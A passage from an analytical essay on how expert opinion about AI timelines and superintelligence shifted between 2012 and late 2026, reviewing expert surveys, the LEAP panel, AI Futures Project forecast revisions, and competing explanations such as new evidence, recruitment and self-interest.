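About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" as a result. Dave Min of California had warned at a public meeting that AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands". After Mathur's email, he sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and listed some concerns. Mathur reclassified him, though it isn't obvious that she should have. The second statement may be a fuller account of what Min thinks, or it may be what his press office wanted on the record. Experts at AI companies have similar reasons to choose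 their words carefully, so asking them to check their own labels would probably improve the record in some cases and soften it in others.

Records of experts' views tend to be less precise. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) sorts expert statements into three groups of beliefs. People in the "dominance" group expect whoever builds superintelligence first to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Those in the "extinction" group expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. Those in the "replacement" group expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and political order.

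These categories would make a useful labelling scheme, and they separate two kinds of talk about superintelligence that a keyword search would merge. But the paper gives no rule for choosing statements and no count of the experts in each group. Another reason to want such a rule is that all four authors work at ControlAI or Conjecture, organisations worried about superintelligence.

People are also hard to classify. Amadori and colleagues cite one of Amodei's essays as an example of the replacement view and another in support of the dominance view, and they include his 10% to 25% estimate of catastrophe in their discussion of extinction. They acknowledge that many experts hedge between these views. Someone counting supporters of each doctrine would do better to label individual statements and let the same person appear under more than one heading.

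### What is still missing

Limited access to social media data has become a serious obstacle. The tweets Anthis and colleagues collected stop on 20 April 2023, because Twitter closed the service academics had used to download them. They cover the first weeks of argument over the pause letter, but end just before Hinton left Google and the statement on extinction came out. Much of the later argument, including Coxon's, also took place on Twitter.

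The closure makes it hard to sample everyone who tweets about AI, but it is still practical to follow a few hundred known people, as Amram does by collecting politicians' posts. The Polarization Research Lab runs a daily dashboard that tracks the public statements of all 535 members of Congress, including posts and newsletters, according to Dartmouth's *New Tool Tracks What Members of Congress Say and Do*.

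Research on AI experts needs something similar, which none of these studies provides. A researcher could select several hundred people by a published rule, with set numbers from universities, companies, forecasting groups and policy institutes, and collect everything they say about AI in public. The list would have to keep people who stop discussing AI or change jobs. If an academic joins OpenAI and starts talking about superintelligence, that person has changed what they talk about, but a count by profession would record a change in the mix of experts. New experts would form a separate group so that they didn't affect the trend among the original members. The closest equivalent so far is the group of 13 people whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed twice.

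Even a good panel would miss private opinion. If Coxon is right that senior people at AI companies soften their words for the press, public talk of superintelligence could rise because they had become more frank, even if their opinions had not changed.

The most immediate limitation of these studies is when their data end. Fast and Horvitz's newspaper articles end in May 2016, Anthis and colleagues' articles in June 2024, and the podcast episodes in March 2026, all before the employees' letter, the September warnings and Christiano's lectures. Amram's record extends to November 2026, but it covers politicians and doesn't compare what they said about catastrophic risk with everything else they said about AI. These studies therefore can't show whether experts gave superintelligence a larger share of their attention that autumn or simply talked more about AI of every kind.

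## What do repeated surveys and forecasts of experts show?

Public statements reveal only what experts choose to say, so researchers ask experts what they believe. They later repeat the question with the same people to learn whether their views have changed.

Asking the same people again matters because nearly every survey of experts has a skewed sample. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers expect human-level AI within ten years. They find the subject more interesting than their colleagues do, so 60 of them answer a survey, compared with 90 of the other 800. The response rate is only 15%, and 40% of the replies come from people who expect it within ten years, twice their true share. If the same 150 people answer a year later and 30 of them give earlier dates, then those 30 have changed their forecasts, even though the sample is unrepresentative. If 150 different people answer, a similar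 shift could just mean that the second survey drew a different mix of researchers.

Changes in wording can also spoil the comparison. In 2023, a change of definition alone moved the academics' median date for AGI by 69 years, so a survey that switched definitions between rounds could show a shift of decades even if nobody had changed their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies anchoring as another problem, in which a number or example in the question pulls answers towards it.

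### The surveys of 2012 to 2016

Müller and Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For two further questions, about takeoff, respondents assumed that such a machine existed and estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The dates and percentages below are medians.

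| Group | Replies | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Superintelligence within 2 more years | Within 30 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conference on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
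| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The headline figure of 75% was heavily influenced by people who had chosen to attend a conference about building general AI. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies and gave 90%, while the most-cited authors gave 50%. All four groups thought a two-year takeoff was unlikely.

Etzioni's 2016 poll seemed to contradict this survey, but its results are compatible with the forecasts of the survey's most-cited authors. In the poll, 92.5% of respondents put superintelligence more than twenty-five years away or said it would never come. The most-cited authors had given human-level machines an even chance by 2050, and superintelligence an even chance in the thirty years after that. Adding the two is crude, but it gives a date of about 2080, sixty-four years after Etzioni's poll, so anyone who held those views would have ticked "more than 25 years".

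Etzioni's respondents could also tick only one box and could not give a probability. Someone who gave superintelligence a 15% chance by 2041 would naturally choose the same box as someone who gave it almost none. The one real difference between the two surveys is that a quarter of Etzioni's respondents said "never". Müller and Bostrom's takeoff questions could not identify such people, because respondents had to assume that human-level machines would exist.

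### Three rounds from AI Impacts

The research group AI Impacts began a larger series of surveys in 2016. It wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and asked each of them one of two main questions. Some forecast when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines could fully replace people in every *occupation*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 round.

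| Round | Sampled from | Replies | Even chance for all tasks by | Even chance for all occupations by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | The same two | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

The two dates are about seventy to a hundred years apart in every round. They should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the gap suggests that many respondents were not reporting a settled belief.

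Forecast dates have moved unevenly in the surveys since Müller and Bostrom, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a consistent shift toward earlier dates. The forecast date for AI to perform all tasks barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. The date for all occupations moved 26 years later, then 48 years earlier. Müller and Bostrom's overall median of 2040 was earlier than any of these dates, though it was for an easier milestone.

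ChatGPT came out between the second and third rounds and probably accounts for much of the fall. The surveys cannot show how much, because each round drew a new sample and the 2023 round added four new sources of names. In the closest thing to a test, Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019. The date by which this group expected an even chance of human-level AI had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but the result gives no sign that individual researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner in those years.

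Even the medians depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance by 2035, a 50% chance by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2100. Analysts fit a curve to each person's points and then combine thousands of curves into one. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined ways of doing this for AI Impacts, and several defensible methods give different dates.

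AI Impacts also repeated a question about the intelligence explosion. Respondents read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further progress, and that within five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. In 2016, 29% called it likely or quite likely, 21% gave it about an even chance, and half thought it unlikely. In later rounds a similar share, about half or slightly more, gave it at least an even chance.

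The forecast date for human-level AI moved thirteen years earlier, while opinion about the explosion argument hardly changed. That makes sense if people treat when human-level AI arrives and how fast it improves afterward as separate questions. But the wording may also have made the argument easy to accept, because it describes what the feedback loop *could* do if AI already did nearly all research. In the 2016 survey, respondents gave a median 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them.

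### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the nearest thing to an ideal survey. It has surveyed the same group roughly every month since June 2025 and is due to continue through 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

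Only 20 of the 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel mostly reflects the views of informed people outside the leading companies. About four fifths of the panel (277 experts) took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, well above the 15% who answered AI Impacts' survey in 2023.

Experts' answers varied little by field. In the first three waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This counts against the common idea that economists are the skeptics and industry people the enthusiasts, although groups of sixty or seventy are too small to reveal modest differences.

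Individual experts disagreed a great deal. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The most confident quarter gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter 30% or less. About a year later, in November 2026, one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved using AI. A single early success doesn't prove that 60% was wrong, but few panellists can have expected it so soon.

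### The wave on AI research

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about AI's role in AI research, because some experts believe it could cause an explosion in AI capabilities. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

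One reader of the results pointed out that the set contained only fifteen problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them. The models had therefore improved less than the jump suggests. But the panel also knew, or could have known, how small the test was, and still expected progress to take five years.

The other published questions were only indirectly related to an intelligence explosion. The median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centers to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030. Experts gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 there would be three companies worth $10 billion each with five or fewer employees. Both forecasts are compatible with either steady growth or a feedback loop, so they provide little evidence about whether the panel expects a fast takeoff.

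### Wave 8: the same people, nine months later

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute asked again, as it had in the first wave, how important AI will have been by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and Level 10, the top, is comparable to the rise of humans.

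Among experts who answered both waves, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's rose less, from 7.18 to 7.25. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both waves, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one.

The levels are ranks, so a fifth of a level has no exact meaning. The same answers show a clearer change in the share of matched experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome, which rose from 38% to 53%. Some of these experts had presumably moved up from Level 7. Experts as a group became somewhat more impressed with AI in those nine months, but they still did not expect something on the scale of superintelligence, and gave Level 10 only an 11% chance.

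In the same wave, experts also forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

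News reports could easily turn this into "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the condition matters. An even chance of arrival by 2050, multiplied by an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century at all, makes 40%. The point at which AGI becomes more likely than not would come later, perhaps in the late 2050s. (Multiplying one median by another is only a rough guide to what any individual thinks.)

Panellists also forecast the *time horizon* measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. This is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At a success rate of 80%, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

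### What the 23% meant

LEAP deliberately based its question about AGI on what most panellists will agree on, because votes can be counted. Nobody can score a forecast about whether "AGI exists" if people are still arguing about it. A similar question in the first wave led to an argument.

Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute first reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of this scenario, but it had asked panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

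A forecast of a vote share is different from a probability. One forecaster might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panellist will say so, and otherwise expect no votes for "rapid". Both can reasonably answer 23%, although the first gives rapid progress no chance. The second forecaster's best answer is 23% if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, but would be zero if it scored them by absolute error.

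Readers raised the problem in November 2025, including in comments under *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its wording. It now says the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction did not change the answers, though. At least one panellist later said he had misread the question, and others probably also gave the probability of rapid progress instead of forecasting the vote. The figure is therefore not a reliable measure of either.

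Critics also objected that the slow scenario was not very slow. In it, AI did about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots unloaded dishwashers in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress had no lower option. One of the panel's researchers replied that the phrase "best matching" covered such people, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That defence is reasonable, but a set of options like this can still make a middling answer seem more ambitious than it would on its own.

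A survey the institute published in 2023 gave it good reason to worry about wording. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

The dispute concerned one of eighteen questions and doesn't affect the matched comparison in Wave 8. A similar dispute arose over a later wave. Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary left out qualifications that were in the full report. The question was when AI would beat human forecasting, which Good Judgment sells, so the company had a commercial interest in the answer.

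### The panel on risk, and its silence since July

The next wave, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period:

| If AI progress to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
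| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A 10% chance of such a disaster this century is a grave forecast, but it is far lower than Christiano's "coin flip" within three years, even considering that an AI takeover would not have to kill a tenth of humanity.

The latest wave with published results appears to be the tenth, which closed on 7 July 2026, three weeks before the employees' letter. There is therefore no public data on what this panel has believed since the warnings of that autumn. The claim that experts in general changed their minds then may be true, but it can't yet be checked against this panel, which is the best source for testing it.

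### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

Unlike LEAP, the AI Futures Project is a handful of specialists who publish their individual forecasts and explain every change. These are the median dates forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, and Eli Lifland.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for an intelligence explosion | 2030, for a "superhuman coder" |
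| December 2025 | Late 2029, for the automated coder | Mid-2032, for the automated coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028, for the automated coder | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | The same |

The milestones differ between rows of the table, which makes the record harder to interpret. A superhuman coder is a somewhat more demanding milestone than an automated coder, and both come before a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace all of a company's human researchers.

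When the *AI 2027* scenario came out, the year in its title was already earlier than the median forecast of its lead author, Kokotajlo. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, explained that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had later medians.

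This caused trouble in the winter of 2025–26, when newspapers reported that the project had postponed its predictions. The team had moved its dates back, but *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that the Guardian, the Washington Post and others compared an old most likely year with a new median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and 40% spread thinly over all later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029. Comparing the two would suggest a two-year delay even if the forecast had not changed.

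By April, forecast dates were getting earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier, partly because METR had released a new version of its time horizons.

In August the team added a method that depended less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The part above 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff implied, it would arrive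 in late 2027.

Two other methods, one based on time horizons and one on company revenue, gave Kokotajlo about the same date, which gave him some confidence. But he had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and the team acknowledged that it might unconsciously have picked values that confirmed its views. The team also announced a change in the wording of its forecasts, which would now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, members had been inconsistent about whether to allow for governments slowing AI development.

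### November 2026: the model is surprised

Less than three months later, on 10 November, the team moved its forecasts much further. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive of their forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November.

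They responded in two ways. First, they extended several recent trends in a straight line or a steady curve. The trend in AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, pointed to a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027. The trend in how much of Anthropic's research its AI could handle pointed to late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI helped them pointed to mid-2028.

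They also returned to their main model, which simulates many possible futures under different assumptions, and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the median date was later. They all settled on 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would follow before 2028.

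A result that one's model gave less than a 4% chance can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. The team mostly took it to mean that the model was wrong, and looked for faults in it without reaching firm conclusions. But METR's estimate was imprecise, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A figure near the bottom of that range would have been much less surprising under the team's model. It also seems questionable to keep only the futures that a model rated very unlikely and then trust its predictions about what happens next in them.

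The methods are less independent than they appear, because much of the evidence came from a single company. The team published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and it warned of possible errors. In the same post, it called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. None of this shows that the forecast is wrong, and the team had recently moved its dates later when the evidence supported it. But the change to 2027 relies heavily on one uncertain measurement.

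Before METR's report, other specialists had come to expect faster AI progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one researcher roughly doubled their estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, and described these guesses as unstable. The new estimate still left more than a 70% chance that this would not happen by then.

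### Why do the panel and the specialists differ so much?

The forecasts of the specialists and the LEAP panellists differ partly because the two groups answered different questions. Under LEAP's definition, AGI has to be on sale, affordable and good at every office job, and a majority of panellists then have to acknowledge it. A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one company in 2027 without meeting any of those conditions. The specialists also assume that nobody slows AI down, while the panellists have to allow for regulation, war and recession.

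Different definitions cannot explain most of the gap between the two forecasts. AI that can automate all white-collar work is fairly close to what LEAP means by AGI, and the specialists thought it might well arrive before 2028. The median LEAP panellist gave AGI only a one-in-four chance by 2039, even assuming it would arrive eventually. The months between the forecasts cannot explain the gap either, because in April 2026, when the panel was answering, Kokotajlo already expected an automated coder in 2028.

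People who expect AI to change everything soon are much more likely to join a group that forecasts this, and members of the group then influence one another. Kokotajlo, for instance, used a longer doubling time, five months, than he would have chosen from his own reading of the data, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another forecaster he respected. Such deference is sensible, but it makes several similar forecasts from one group weaker evidence than the same number from people who don't know each other.

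A small pilot survey, published by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, gives a better idea of where the disagreement lies. Eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would run three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029. The survey measured progress by growth in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of methods, so doubling both quadruples it. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

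The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The researchers then asked both groups to suppose that AI had outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The experts' median stayed at about 20%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the gap disappeared under this shared assumption, which suggests that the groups differed mainly over whether AI would become that capable at research.

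The experts and superforecasters disagreed about what would come next. They were asked about several extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or the world's energy use doubling or halving in one year. For each event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even under the assumption that progress had become three or even ten times faster. The experts tended to think that such speed implied AGI, which would transform the physical world, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to impede that change. With eighteen participants, the percentages are imprecise, but a disagreement this large is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

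The LEAP panel seems to share the superforecasters' instinct. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast that rich economies would be growing by only 5% a year in 2050, even assuming that AI would match or surpass the best humans in both mental and physical work by 2030. That is more than double the recent rate, but much less than one would expect twenty years after a fast takeoff. The panel and the specialists therefore disagree about how much very capable AI would change as well as when it will arrive.

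Neither side's record is good enough to give much confidence that it is more likely to be right. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that asked 169 people about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions could be scored, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found subject experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. On AI, both groups had expected slower progress than occurred. Todd thought a forecaster would have done pretty well on AI by assuming that whatever company leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months.

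LEAP's experts also underestimated progress, on the programming test and again on METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, and its 2026 model then apparently predicted too little. Both groups' most recent errors were underestimates, so it would be reasonable to move the panel's dates somewhat earlier. How much earlier is a matter of judgment, because an error of a few years in forecasting a test score is a poor guide to the date of something as demanding as AGI.

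## Why does the emphasis of expert debate change?

Between 2022 and 2026 the public debate about AI changed subject several times, while most of the experts who answered the same survey question twice gave similar answers. Changing beliefs are therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the swings. Four other causes are plausible, and each should leave its own trace:

| Possible cause | What one would expect to find |
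|---|---|
| New results change minds | The same people revise their forecasts soon after a result, to later dates as well as earlier ones |
| New people enter the debate or gain a hearing | The average moves, while people who were already speaking say much the same as before |
| Companies and campaigners gain from the subject | People with something to gain raise it more than equally informed people without, and stop when it costs them |
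| Letters and crises give journalists a story | Coverage jumps within days, repeats the letter's wording and then fades |
| Words change meaning | The word appears more often in texts about the same things as before |

### Experts who changed their minds

Hinton had thought that machines more intelligent than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but in interviews in May 2023 he explained why he now thought they could come sooner. Recent language models had impressed him, including one at Google that could explain why a joke was funny. Years of trying to make computers learn more like brains had also led him to suspect that the method computers already used was better. A large language model had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, yet contained far more knowledge than any one person has. Thousands of copies could also learn different things and share them instantly,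 which people cannot do.

ChatGPT was the turning point for Bengio. He wrote in 2023 that he had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now thought it would likely take five to twenty years. He had known for years about the arguments about losing control of AI but had not acted on them, and he admitted that it is hard to accept that one's life's work might be dangerous.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio had an obvious financial reason to change his mind, and Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely. Bengio did gain influence, and by October 2024 he was chairing a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026, *AI going rogue?*). But that was more than a year after he had changed his mind.

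Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, saw the same models and was not alarmed. He thought systems trained mainly on text lacked much of what intelligence requires. So how experts reacted to the results of 2022 and 2023 depended on their earlier views. The results alarmed people who already thought, or were ready to think, that a program good at language might understand something.

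The AI Futures Project offers a better test, because its members publish dated forecasts with reasons. They postponed their predicted dates in 2025 and moved them earlier in 2026. In April, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo became impressed with a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. The group also kept comparing real progress with its *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July a preliminary analysis of newer data gave about 75%. Forecasters who mainly wanted attention would have had little reason to postpone their predictions in 2025.

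In November, Lifland and colleagues named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason for moving their dates to 2027. Kokotajlo wrote the next day that he felt afraid, sad and angry, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Changes His Tune*, on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The article also points out that METR removed from the public version of its report some of the evidence for its judgement that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders who revised their forecasts because of the report were therefore relying partly on METR's word.

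Others revised their views that autumn for different reasons. In October Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, compared his old projections for the end of 2026 with what had happened and found that progress had been faster than he projected. Mowshowitz reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030. Interest in AI brings both men an audience for their writing or broadcasts, but that was equally true before they changed their forecasts.

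Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but complained that they came late. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months, and that people should have responded then. If he is right, METR's report mattered partly because it gave people a respectable reason to say what the evidence already supported.

The blogger Karthik Tadepalli changed his mind in the opposite direction. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, published on 22 November, Tadepalli (2026) said he had become less comfortable with the position he had endorsed. He pointed out that METR had studied how far AI was automating AI research, while people who doubt that superintelligence is near usually doubt the next step, from automated research to machines that excel at everything. They could therefore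 accept every number in METR's report and still doubt that step.

### New voices and larger audiences

The emphasis of public debate can change without anyone changing their mind if different people take part. The 2024 study of AI safety's culture by Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors describes how this could happen. The people whom the field had recruited and trained spread out through companies, universities and policy organisations, where they could continue to influence the wider debate about AI. A small community that trained its members in the 2010s would therefore be heard in many more places by the 2020s.

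Paul Christiano's career fits this pattern, because his audience changed much more than his subject. He helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, when few people outside the field knew his name. By November 2026 he had run AI safety at a government institute, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and received international coverage for three lectures. But Mowshowitz also lists Christiano's predictions among the notable reactions to METR's report, so the lectures may reflect new evidence as well as a larger audience.

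Survey data up to the spring of 2026 roughly fit this explanation. The LEAP panel answered the same question about AI's importance twice, nine months apart, and three quarters of its members stayed close to their first answer. However, the panel has few members from the leading AI companies, whose staff would have seen new results first.

People join a field when it looks important, and ChatGPT made AI safety look important to many who had ignored it. Recruitment is therefore partly a delayed effect of new results. It also cannot explain why Hinton and Bengio changed their emphasis, since both had worked on neural networks for decades.

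A third possibility, besides conversion and recruitment, is that insiders become more frank. If Coxon was right that senior people had been softening their words for the press, part of the shift in September 2026 was people saying in public what they already thought. An anonymous annual staff survey would detect this, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published one.

### Who gains from talk of superintelligence?

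Many critics think debate turns to superintelligence because powerful people profit from the subject. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, argues that talk of existential risk works mainly as an ideological distraction from the concentration of data and computing power in a few companies. He says the leading companies can present themselves as the only ones competent to keep AI safe, and so escape rules on competition and privacy. He adds that a financial bubble further amplifies this talk, with trillions of dollars going into hardware that soon loses its value while revenues lag behind.

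Bareis and colleagues likewise see "strategic opportunism" in the alarming claims of some well-known figures, which they say bring attention, political power and venture capital. Alex Cranz makes the case more bluntly in *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (The A.V. Club, 2026), describing a "three-year-long branding exercise" by people who stand to profit from AI. Cranz complains that these people ask politicians to regulate them while fighting any effort to stop development.

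The events of 2023 lend this some support. The White House's voluntary commitments and the licences Altman proposed both applied to future models, so companies did benefit from a debate about the future.

Companies can exploit an alarm they did not start, though, so benefiting from the debate is weaker evidence of their motives than it looks. El Louadi infers the purpose of the talk from its effects. Bareis and colleagues examined the assumptions about AI in 81 academic papers, which cannot reveal why an executive speaks. They also say that JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped to put existential risk at the centre of American policymaking, which is hard to reconcile with Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris.

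El Louadi's argument also depends on the premise that nothing resembling self-improving AI had appeared by November 2025, when he was writing. If the danger is imaginary, self-interest is a natural explanation for why clever people talk about it. But the Korean article *An Era in Which AI Develops AI* (Jeong, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development tasks with people only supervising. That is short of an intelligence explosion, but it gives people a reason other than self-interest to discuss one.

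The philosopher Dan Williams, who is skeptical of the boldest forecasts, rejects the idea that the people making them are frauds. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. Some of them have paid for saying so. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later dropped the condition.)

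People who stayed at the companies have also asked for measures their employers might not welcome. Jeong reports that 22 researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, published a joint paper on 28 September 2026 about the danger of an intelligence explosion. Among them were OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta. They wanted companies to report how much of their research AI was doing, regulators to station supervisors inside the companies, and a way to cut back or suspend development that failed safety standards. A pause would hit the leading companies first, though a cynic could argue that large companies can afford supervisors more easily than small ones.

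People can be both sincere and self-interested, and campaigners have interests too. In *AI #196* (2026), Mowshowitz says he is grateful to be trusted to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. That gives him influence, which is valuable even if he takes no profit. People who play down superintelligence also have interests. Jensen Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, and LeCun runs a rival company.

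The interest argument's biggest weakness is that it can fit almost anything. Fear of superintelligence might attract investors and favourable laws, but it might also frighten voters into blocking data centres. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that the second possibility was the worry in Washington and Silicon Valley by autumn 2026. Explaining both warnings and reassurance by the speaker's interests can be tested only if the explanation specifies in advance which of the two serves those interests.

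### Letters, resignations and the news

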